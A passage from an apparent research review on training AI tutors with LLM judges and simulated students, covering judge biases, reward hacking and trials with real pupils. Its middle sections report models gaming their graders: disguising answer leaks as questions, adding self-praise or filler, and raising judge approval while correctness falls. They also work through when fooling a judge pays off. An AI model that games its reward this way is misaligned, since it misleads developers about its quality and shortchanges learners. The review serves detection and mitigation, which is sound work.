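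Jurenka and colleagues asked learners for their impressions but didn't use these to validate the automatic judges. After a 45-minute session, people who had used LearnLM-Tutor felt more confident about applying what they had learned than people who had used Gemini 1.0. This was the only significant difference among seven questions, and the researchers didn't follow up with a test of whether the confidence was justified.

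None of these studies validated a judge against readers' test results. This matters because ratings and estimated learning can disagree, as they did in Kadir's simulations. The prompted tutor, which both the people and the judges disliked, gave about 15 times as many hints and produced a larger gain in estimated mastery, 0.70 against 0.40. Kadir attributes the larger gain to excessive help that inflates short-term performance. That may be right, but the students were simulated with Bayesian knowledge tracing, so the experiment can't show which tutor would teach a child more.

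A developer could test whether a judge predicts learning by giving twenty explanations of regrouping to different groups of children and testing each group a week later on new problems, such as 72 − 35. The judge would score the same explanations without access to the results. If children given the highest-scoring explanations did no better than the others, the judge's agreement with teachers would be a poor reason to use it as a reward.

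## How tutors exploit a grader's taste for length, confidence and style

An AI grader that agrees with teachers about most replies can still give extra points for length, a confident tone or a tidy layout, whether or not these help the child. A tutor earns those points thousands of times during training, so it may learn to write long, confident, tidy replies instead of teaching.

### Changing one feature at a time

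Long replies often contain more help, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a judge is biased. A controlled test compares two versions of one reply that differ only in the feature being tested. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. Four reward models and three prompted judges chose between the versions, and three people judged each pair.

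The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, although the extra words were mostly padding. Other researchers had already noticed this preference, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a correction for it in automatic evaluation.

The effect was much smaller in the test closest to teaching. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) added the sentence "This was observed during practice", which gives an athlete nothing to act on, to coaching feedback graded by GPT-4o. The average specificity score rose from 2.95 to 3.00, and the score for how easily an athlete could act on the feedback rose from 2.20 to 2.25.

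Studies that didn't hold content fixed also disagree about length. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a bias towards longer responses in spoken dialogues of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people, so people share much of it. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), however, found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and score. The preference evidently depends on the judge and the task, so a developer has to measure it for the judge in use.

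Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, but confidence wasn't one of them. A direct test for a tutor would compare how a grader scores "The mistake is in the ones column" and "I think the mistake may be in the ones column". The hedged version may be better, since a tutor who has seen only the answer 46 can't be sure how the child got it.

Indirect evidence suggests that judges give replies credit for sounding like good answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave judges a mathematics problem, its correct answer and a worthless reply. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct marked a reply containing only the words "Thought process:" as correct on 86% of problems. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only one of the 14 worthless replies tested. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' judge was a larger model from the Qwen2.5 family, but it had a different task and different prompts.

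Formatting produced the largest shift in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. But the adults who took part may like lists more than a nine-year-old does, and a numbered list of steps can also do the child's work for her.

People and models differed more clearly on flattery. The three prompted judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. One flattering answer began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" If a tutor opened this way with a child who had just written 46, she could miss that her answer is wrong.

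Telling an AI grader to ignore style may not stop style from affecting its grades. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to 180 student answers without changing their content. Two language models were told to grade only the content, but their essay grades still shifted by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations.

Almost all of this evidence comes from general chat or from grading students, not from tutoring. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) is closer to tutoring because it compares feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. An LLM judge rated the teaching assistants' feedback lower than people did and the model's feedback higher. Style could explain this, but so could other differences between the two.

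### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose a student writes 63 − 29 = 46, and a tutor model generates eight equally good replies, four of which open with "Great effort!" The judge scores those four 0.02 higher. The group's mean is then halfway between the two scores, and the standard deviation is 0.01. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the replies with praise get +1 and the others get −1. A bonus of 0.2 would have produced the same values.

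The bonus has less influence on each comparison when the replies also differ in quality. But it favours the same two words every time, while the better reply varies from one comparison to the next.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far this goes. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. If praise adds δ to the reward and makes no other difference, the model that maximises reward minus penalty satisfies

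odds of praise after training = odds before × e^(δ/β)

If the tutor initially gives praise in 10% of its replies (odds of 1 to 9), δ is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of 148 and the tutor ends up giving praise in 94% of replies. With β at 0.05, the share ends at 23%. Without a penalty, it keeps rising toward 100%.

But a tutor can't learn a trick it never tries. Lyu and colleagues calculated each worthless reply's "exposure", which is how often the starting model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of their 36 main training runs. The reply it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Their base model produced such replies only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first had to train it to produce them occasionally.

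All 12 of those runs used hard problems. If the judge accepts only one of eight replies, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of 2.65, but if it accepts seven, each gets 0.38. On a hard problem, the accepted reply is often the trick, because the model can't solve it. Training is therefore most likely to reinforce a trick on the problems that a tutor's simulated student cannot yet solve.

To see what happens when a judge's bias is known exactly, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one to an ordinary judge:

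reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the reply has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer health questions or follow instructions, rewarding one feature per run. Training without any bonus raised the health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
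|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Praising its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Praising its own answer | 478 | 23.7 |

Self-praise, the feature closest to confident wording, took the longest to emerge and did the most damage. On both tasks, it left the model worse than before training. The model never exploited blessings on the instruction task or the fixed format on the health task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the model produced those features.

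The model began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature already tended to accompany good answers. This is a concern for AI tutors because good teachers often encourage their pupils, so ordinary training would already be making praise more common. The bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most judges' real preferences, but the model discovered the features in much the same order when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0.

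### The score rises while quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that when a language model trained for a long time on a reward model's scores, its true quality rose and then fell. They estimated true quality with a separate "gold" reward.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same curve with an LLM judge and a rubric. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of health questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell almost 22 points from its peak.

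Strictness alone would lower a judge's scores throughout training, but it wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's scores rise. The stronger judge might still be wrong about the unusual answers that appear late in training, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers and found that they had become more uniform and template-like.

Problems with known answers allow a firmer test. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school word problems. The reward came from a judge that read the problem and the solution but didn't have the correct answer. The table shows the results on 200 test problems over 150 training steps.

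| Model in training | Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Llama-3.2, 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
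| 1.5 billion | Known answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Approval rose with every judge in the table, without any gain in correctness. Training on the known answers improved the larger model by 5.4 points on a bigger test of 500 problems, so the judge caused its lack of progress in the table. The smaller model made no clear progress even with the known answers, but it didn't get worse either, ending at 32%, so the judge caused its collapse to 2%.

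One accepted solution correctly lists 5 pictures for Randy, 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave it 0.82 out of 1. A busy teacher might also miss the mistake, but Wang tested only models as evaluators.

A developer watching the training logs could easily have missed the problem. In the run with the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller model's accuracy on its own training attempts rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. Wang found that the rise came mostly from more consistent answers. The model gave its most likely answer more often, but that answer was no more likely to be right than before.

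### How often a tutor has to fool the judge

A tutor that leaks answers can be profitable to train even if the judge catches many of the leaks. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward, a dialogue earns the student's solve rate, minus λ if the judge rejects it. Suppose leaking always leads the student to the right answer, while guiding does so half the time and always passes the judge. If a leak fools the judge with probability f, the average rewards are

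leaking: 1 − (1 − f) · λ

guiding: 0.5

Leaking earns the tutor a higher reward whenever f > 1 − 0.5/λ. This means the tutor has to fool the judge more than a third of the time at λ = 0.75, and more than two thirds of the time at λ = 1.5.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues collect four verdicts and require acceptance in all four. If the verdicts are independent and each misses a leak with probability v, all four miss it with probability f = v⁴. At λ = 0.75, leaking then raises the tutor's expected reward only when v is above about 0.76. If the verdicts always agree, f = v and the threshold for v stays at a third.

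| Verdicts required | Threshold for v at λ = 0.75 | Threshold for v at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One, or four that always agree | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two independent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Four independent | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Four independent, each wrongly rejecting 5% of good lessons | 0.62 | 0.83 |

The last row shows a drawback of requiring unanimity. If each verdict wrongly rejects 5% of good lessons, four of them together reject about 19%. Guiding then earns less reward, so leaking becomes worthwhile at a lower threshold.

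Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they use several judges to avoid overfitting to one. But all four verdicts come from the same model, and a brief, polite leak might well pass the two that concern the tutor's manner. If the model misses a leak once, it will probably miss it again, so the real threshold is likely closer to the first row than to the third.

The tutors learned to disguise leaks. When the penalty for leaking was low, some supplied fragments of the answer as questions, such as "2+3=?". For 63 − 29, a tutor could ask "What do 30 and 4 make?", which leaves the child nothing to work out about regrouping. Gemma3, the judge used for testing, found few leaks by the tutor trained at λ = 1.5, so obvious leaks apparently didn't increase its reward. But Gemma3 could also have missed well-disguised leaks that got past the judge used in training.

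A disguised leak also has to occur often enough for training to reinforce it. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a trick was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it clearly became established. If a tutor disguises a leak in 5% of 16,000 dialogues and fools the judge half the time, it receives 400 rewards, which is within that range. The range comes from one small model and much cruder tricks, so it is only a rough guide.

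### Four checks, in order

Before training, the developer can take a hundred replies from the untrained tutor and make several altered copies of each: one with an added sentence that has no content, one without the hedges, one with the prose turned into a list, and one that opens with praise. The judge scores the originals and the copies, and the average change in score for each alteration measures the judge's preference for that feature. The developer should test bad replies in the same way, since a reply that gives away the answer, 34, might pass once it includes a compliment and a question mark. The developer should also count how often the tutor already produces each feature, because the exposure calculation requires it. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled responses for this count, about 5% of the number in one training run.

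During training, the developer should plot the judge's score against the average length of the replies. Steady growth in length, as in PEARL's dialogues, is a warning sign. If the score rises only because replies are getting longer, replies of the same length from early and late in training will have similar scores.

The same comparison can reveal phrases that have become more common. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for such changes in training logs. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that read each step separately missed it in three, because a single answer with a compliment looks normal.

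Length won't reveal every problem. In one of Wang's runs, the wrong solutions that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, and the other solutions averaged 183. So the developer also needs a judge from another model family to regrade a sample of replies at regular intervals. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so using it is affordable every 20 steps but not for every reply.

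Judges of similar size can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they accept. Late in the training of Wang's smaller model, a 7B Qwen judge accepted 47%, an 8B Llama judge 76% and a 7B OLMo judge 89%. The model in training was also a Qwen model, so a judge from the same family isn't always the easiest to fool.

Two graders can also share a weakness. Several of Wang and colleagues' exploitative models scored about as well as the normally trained one on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model. The researchers suspect that the exploited features also raised that grader's scores.

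In the last check, teachers read the highest-scoring replies, because exploitation will be most common there. The developer should mix these with ordinary replies and hide the scores. If a trick appears in 10% of the top replies, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one example. The teachers should solve each problem before reading the reply, or they too may accept an error such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

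### Remedies and what they cost

The developer can correct for length by subtracting the points that padding adds. If adding 20 empty words raises the score by 0.05 in the padding test, a reply 40 words longer than average loses 0.10. The developer should take this estimate from the padding test, because a correction based on the overall correlation between length and score would also penalise useful explanations for being long. A penalty for extra turns, like PEARL's, can keep whole dialogues short, but it could also stop a tutor from helping a child who needs more time.

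A developer who owns the reward model can retrain it instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer also had an exaggerated feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with no loss of general accuracy. Most of the improvement was for vagueness and jargon, while disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the reward models had not overrated either feature before retraining and underrated both afterwards. Retraining is therefore worthwhile only against biases that the controlled test has found.

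Another remedy is to replace one overall score with a rubric of separate criteria. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but a model can still exploit a weak judge's mistakes on each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training on medical tasks and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

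In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, if a tutoring criterion is "locates the error and gives the child a next step", a judge may give full credit to "Look at the ones column again". Splitting the criterion in two should help.

Even a strong judge is limited by its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant than the original's. A tutoring rubric therefore also needs criteria that penalize false statements and unnecessary material.

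Rewording the rubric may achieve very little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by imitating the wording that the judge rewarded. Separately, four rounds of changes to a rubric's content failed to improve a judge of code quality. Making that judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with experts by 9.3 percentage points. That is only five of the 54 test cases, but the change takes little extra work.

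Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns reward at every step, but grades all replies to the same question on the same criteria. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. It required no extra calls to the judge and barely changed the training reward. If two criteria say nearly the same thing, such as "is clear" and "is easy to follow", the developer should drop them together. Otherwise, one will usually remain and reward the same trick.

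An ensemble of judges helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses an ensemble as the training reward, along with a measure of how much the judges disagree. It also reports that changing the judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same, which is a reason not to depend on a single judge. But three judges cost about three times as much as one similar judge, and they don't eliminate reward hacking. A 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states in its title that ensembles of reward models "Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking".

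The penalty for moving away from the starting model works against every kind of exploitation, including kinds the developer hasn't thought of. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on a small judge's scores for school mathematics. Without a penalty, the model began to add brackets and HTML tags, and its score rose sharply after its accuracy had peaked. The penalty prevented the worst of this. Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from settings where small changes to the model sharply change the reward, also did so and gave better final accuracy than the penalty.

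The usual penalty limits both good and bad habits. If asking about the ones column deserves an extra 0.05 in reward, the β that limits empty praise to 23% of replies also limits that question to 23%.

A known trick is easy to block, but the model may then learn another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one worthless reply, and in all four the model learned to exploit a different one.

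Stopping training early can help more than any of these changes to the reward. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the model trained without dropout scored 67.5% at its peak, while the best dropout version averaged 57.4% late in training. To find the peak, the developer has to keep running the stronger judge, because the training judge's score doesn't show when it has passed. Mahmoud and colleagues use a measure that doesn't need the stronger judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the stronger panel's score.

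## Testing the tutor on real learners

A tutor that passes all these checks may still teach well only with the simulated student it was trained on. The easiest way to find out is to test it with simulated students not used in its training. The developer then needs to test it with real learners, which few developers have done.

### Simulated students the tutor has never met

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes such a check for software that chooses a student's next exercise. This software usually relies on a statistical model of how students learn, which the developer fits to old records. If the same model also simulates the students in the test, the test won't reveal how the model's mistakes harmed the policy for choosing exercises. The remedy is to fit several different student models and test every policy on each of them. The policies are the rows of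 the matrix, and the student models are the columns.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each is the average number of regrouping problems, out of ten, that a simulated child solves alone after her lessons.

| Tutor | Student used in training | Student with a written record of her faulty rule | Student fine-tuned on real transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tutor | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Tutor A | 8.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
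| Tutor B | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose tutor A. Averaging the columns barely separates the two, since A averages 6.07 and B 6.13. On a strict reading of the matrix, one tutor is better than another only if it scores higher in every column. By that standard, B is better than the current tutor but A isn't, because the student with the recorded rule learns less from A than from the current tutor. So B is the one worth testing in a school. The same standard can't rank A against B, because each scores higher in at least one column.

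PEARL tested a small part of such a matrix by using two older simulators as the student. Its tutor still scored higher than the starting model, but PEARL's own judge assigned the scores both times. A full matrix for a language-model tutor would have to vary the judge as well as the student.

The simulated students in the matrix's columns also have to differ in how they respond to a wrong diagnosis. In Do and colleagues' test, all seven models corrected themselves nearly as often after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one. If three of those models were the columns, the results would look consistent, but every column would overrate a tutor that never diagnoses anything. At least one column should therefore be a simulated student trained to keep its misconception.

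The matrix can still favor a policy that does no better with real students. Doroudi and his colleagues ran two experiments with a tutor for fractions. In the first, they relied on a single student model, which overestimated their adaptive policy, and real students did not learn significantly more from it. In the second, they used the matrix to pick a simple policy that several models predicted would win, and again they found no significant difference. In retrospect, they concluded that the new students differed from those in the old records and that the new policy presented problems in a very different order from the one used when the records were collected. Every model had learned from those same records, so adding more models of that kind would not have exposed either problem.

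### How simulated winners did with people

Researchers have derived teaching policies from models of students since the 1960s. By the end of 2018, they had run about 40 controlled experiments in which a policy learned from student data chose what a real student would do next.

| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| The learned policy beat every policy it was compared with | 21 |
| It helped only the weaker students | 4 |
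| It beat some of the other policies | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| It lost | 1 |

Much of that success came against weak baselines. About 70% of the successful experiments compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other policies that nobody had shown to work, compared with 35% of the unsuccessful ones. The setting mattered too. Of 15 classroom experiments, three found a clear advantage for the learned policy and four more found one only for some students.

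The results also depended on the subject. Learned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments on material like foreign vocabulary, where knowing one word hardly affects learning the next. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson had students learn German words. On a delayed test, students who chose which words to practise did 53% better than those who practised in random order, and those whose words came from a policy based on a model of memory did 108% better. Psychologists understand forgetting fairly well, and the policy used that knowledge to decide when to bring a word back.

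No learned policy has clearly outperformed the alternatives it was tested against when one topic builds on another, as fractions build on division. Experiments on such material up to 2018 all found mixed results or no significant difference. Subtraction with regrouping also builds on an earlier topic, because a child must understand that 63 is six tens and three ones to make sense of exchanging a ten.

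All these policies chose among exercises and activities that people had prepared in advance. A reward for a language-model tutor influences every sentence the tutor writes, so training has far more room to find something that works only on the simulated student. The earlier results therefore probably overstate how well the new method will work with real learners. They also exclude at least 19 papers that derived policies from real data but never tested them on students, and at least 23 that used only simulated data.

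### From simulation to Dutch high schools

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) followed the tutoring company Futurewhiz's language-model tutor from simulation into daily use. They trained a small "router" that reads the subject and topic and picks one of 20 sets of instructions for the tutor, and they left the tutor's language model unchanged. The "Feynman" instructions have the student explain the topic to the tutor, while the "Coach" instructions have the tutor give warm, step-by-step help.

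This tutor was trained in conversations with language models that played students with high, medium or low motivation. GPT-5 mini judged which of 14 features each conversation showed, such as scaffolding by the tutor and understanding by the student. The reward was a weighted sum of those judgments, with weights based on how strongly each feature correlated with learning outcomes that people had labelled.

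The company then randomly assigned 359 Dutch high-school students to the router or to its standard instructions. In March and April 2026, the students held 656 multi-turn conversations across 13 subjects. The first two rows of the table show the judge's average score, and the last row shows the share of conversations after which the student moved on to practice exercises.

| Measure | Router | Standard instructions |
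|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, simulated students | 0.694 | 0.647 |
| Judge's score, real students | 0.565 | 0.569 |
| Went on to exercises | 19.1% | 19.6% |

The advantage in simulation disappeared with real students. The comparison is imperfect because the live router had trained for only 2,000 steps in simulation, against 16,000 for the benchmark router, and it then kept learning from each day's real conversations. The researchers kept the simulated training short so that the router would not adapt too closely to simulated students.

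The router favoured Feynman in simulation but moved to Coach as real conversations came in. One plausible reason is that a language model can always produce an explanation when the tutor asks for one, whereas a pupil who is stuck may have nothing to say.

Some results look better for the router. Among conversations of at least five turns, those with the router finished about three turns sooner, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. But whether a conversation reaches five turns depends partly on the tutor, so comparing only the long ones is no longer a randomized comparison. Across all conversations, the difference was not significant. To keep exploring, the router also chose its instructions at random, in proportion to its own probabilities, about a fifth of the time. In those cases, students went on to exercises 28.1% of the time. By the formula for comparing two rates, confirming a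 rise from 19.6% to 28.1% takes about 390 conversations of each kind, which is more in total than the whole trial contained.

The judge's scores were slightly higher in conversations that led to exercises, at 0.599 against 0.560. Chang and colleagues take this as support for the score. But the score also depends heavily on the student. In simulation, the tutor averaged 0.733 with motivated students and 0.544 with unmotivated ones, a gap four times as large as the router's lead. Motivated students may therefore raise the tutor's score and also do the exercises regardless of how well it teaches.

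A fairer comparison is between conversations with the same student. Accuracy on the exercises was 76% after higher-scoring conversations and 70% after lower-scoring ones, but the analysis had only 56 cases, and chance could easily produce that gap. Most students did no exercises, so the trial can't show whether anyone learned more.

### Trials that measured learning

Adak and colleagues found some consequence for a learner or a task in 34 studies, but only ten of those measured learning in people. They class the work of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and of Scarlatos and colleagues one level lower, as evidence of success on a task. The chess experts in StudentSim and the teachers who compared He-Yueya and colleagues' worksheets gave opinions, which also don't measure learning.

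The most worrying experiment for developers is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, or with a version of GPT-4 whose prompt contained the solutions, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

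| Tool during practice | Practice score, compared with books | Exam score, compared with books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with hints only | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The practice score corresponds to a simulated student's solve rate while the tutor's words are still in view. Used as a reward, it would have ranked both tools far above books. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chat scored lowest, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they had used it as a crutch. Withholding the answer removed the harm, which supports penalties for answer leakage, but pupils who got hints instead showed no detectable gain over those who had only books. Both tools were GPT-4 with a prompt, so neither was trained with a simulated student or a teaching judge. The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment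 didn't measure what the pupils remembered a week later.

The 2025 trial by the LearnLM team and Eedi gave a more hopeful but much less certain result. Its 165 pupils received prepared hints, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts after changing at most two characters. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics after the LearnLM chats, and 60.7% after chats with human tutors alone.

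A reader of the company's newsletter pointed out that the 95% intervals for these two figures overlap (61.1% to 71.2% and 55.8% to 65.4%). Eedi correctly replied that overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and added that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the 5.5-point difference is about −1.5 to 12.5, and there is roughly a 94% chance that the true difference is above zero. This evidence is promising but well short of proof. With one question per pupil, a trial would need about 1,200 pupils in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

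The trial shows that an AI tutor can do about as well as a human one when a human tutor supervises its messages to pupils, but it doesn't show which part of LearnLM's training was responsible. Google had used AI judges to compare versions of an earlier LearnLM tutor, and the trial didn't test whether that had helped.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found the largest benefit. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students each took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group activities. The median gain with the AI tutor was more than twice as large, and most students also spent less time on the lesson. Instructors had designed the lesson step by step and given the tutor worked solutions to follow. This careful design was evidently enough to produce a good tutor for these students, without any reward from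 simulated students or judges. However, the students were adults at a very selective university, and they took the test straight after the lesson.

The 2026 trials lasted longer. Adak and colleagues report that Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a tutor in high schools for five months, using reinforcement learning to set the difficulty of each student's next practice problem based on signals in the student's interactions. These students did better on an unaided final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can improve what people learn from an AI tutor. But the algorithm chose the exercises, as in the experiments since Atkinson's, and was not rewarded for the tutor's explanations.

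Oreopoulos and Low followed schools with access to Khanmigo for two years and found that access alone often didn't lead to any real tutoring. In a separate experiment on mathematics practice, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues used a delayed test and found that success during practice and lasting learning don't always go together. Both experiments studied how schools can use an AI tutor, so they don't test a reward for training one. They do show why it matters that simulated students never give up, since a real child may stop using the tutor.

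None of these trials compared a tutor before and after training on a reward from simulated students or judges, so they don't show whether the tutor learned anything useful from that training.

### Why asking the learners isn't enough

Learners' own reports of how much they learned may not be a reliable substitute for a test, though they would be much easier to collect. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in introductory physics at Harvard. Students were randomly assigned to a polished lecture or to a class in which they worked on the lecture's problems themselves, and the groups swapped for a later topic. After each class, the students took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned. They scored higher after working on the problems but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

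According to the researchers, a smooth lecture makes the material seem easy, while struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn. Beginners also have trouble noticing what they don't know. The child who never regroups, for example, finishes her worksheet quickly and without doubting her answers.

Pupils in the Turkish school also misjudged their learning. Those who had practised with the ordinary chat had learned less but didn't think so, and those who had practised with the hints thought they had done better on the exam but had not. Engagement is also an unreliable guide to learning. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment in which a conversational tutor named Ruffle&Riley engaged learners more than reading did but gave them no significant advantage on a test soon afterwards.

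A tutor trained on learners' ratings would therefore probably learn to favour fluent explanations over questions. Ratings can't replace a test, but they are still worth collecting because a child who hates the tutor won't use it.

### A minimal trial

The simplest trial that could test a reward compares learners who use the tutor as it was before training on the reward with learners who use it after training. Both versions should have the same prompt, appearance and lesson time. Adding a group without a tutor would help show whether the tutor is worth having, but not whether the reward improved it, because a general-purpose model may already teach better than a worksheet without that training.

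A computer assigns the pupils to groups at random. Otherwise, keener pupils or teachers may end up with the trained tutor, and their results would count in its favour. The analysis keeps all pupils in their original groups, including those who hardly opened the program. If it counted only the pupils who kept using the program, a tutor that drove a third of them away would look better than it should.

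The test must use new problems, and the children must solve them without the tutor or the transcript. For the child who answered 46, it would contain problems like 72 − 35 and 325 − 74, a few like 68 − 25 that need no regrouping, and perhaps a word problem that doesn't mention subtraction. Each group takes it at least a week after the last lesson. Adding a test straight after the lesson takes little extra work, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the children forgot. The developer should also write down which score counts before anyone sees the results, because a trial with six independent outcomes has a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference when the tutors are equally good.

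The number of children depends on how small a difference the trial should be able to detect. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations of the test score. If scores on a ten-problem test have a standard deviation of three problems, then a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.6 of a problem. That is small for one child but valuable if the tutor reaches millions. For a difference of d standard deviations, the number of learners in each group is

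n = 2 × 7.85 / d²

The constant again gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With d = 0.2, n is about 392 learners per group. Because d is squared, a difference of 0.4 would need only about 98 per group, and a difference of 0.1 would need about 1,570.

It is often easier to assign whole classes, so that every child in a room uses the same tutor. But children in one class share a teacher and a history, and their scores resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and each class has 25 children, the number of learners grows by a factor of

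1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

| Design, for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations | Learners per group |
|---|---|
| Each learner assigned separately | 392 |
| The same, using a test before the lessons that correlates 0.7 with the final test | About 200 |
| Whole classes of 25, intraclass correlation 0.15 | About 1,800, in 73 classes |

The second row shows the benefit of testing children before the lessons. Their scores on that test account for about half of the variation in the final scores (0.7² = 0.49), so the trial needs about half as many children. But if one child in five misses the delayed test, the developer has to start with 490 per group to end up with 392. If children drop out of one group more than the other, starting with larger groups won't make the comparison fair.

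Each child uses an AI tutor on their own screen, so researchers can usually assign children individually rather than by class, and the trial then needs far fewer participants. However, a child with the old tutor may hear a good explanation from a friend with the new one, which would shrink the measured difference. That drawback seems acceptable when the alternative is to recruit 146 classes.

A trial with two groups of 392 is still a large undertaking for a team whose training run cost $400. Smaller trials can show whether children understand the tutor's questions and where they give up, but their learning results need cautious reading. A trial with 50 children per group has only about a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so it would probably find no significant difference even if the reward had worked.

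### Testing the reward across several tutors

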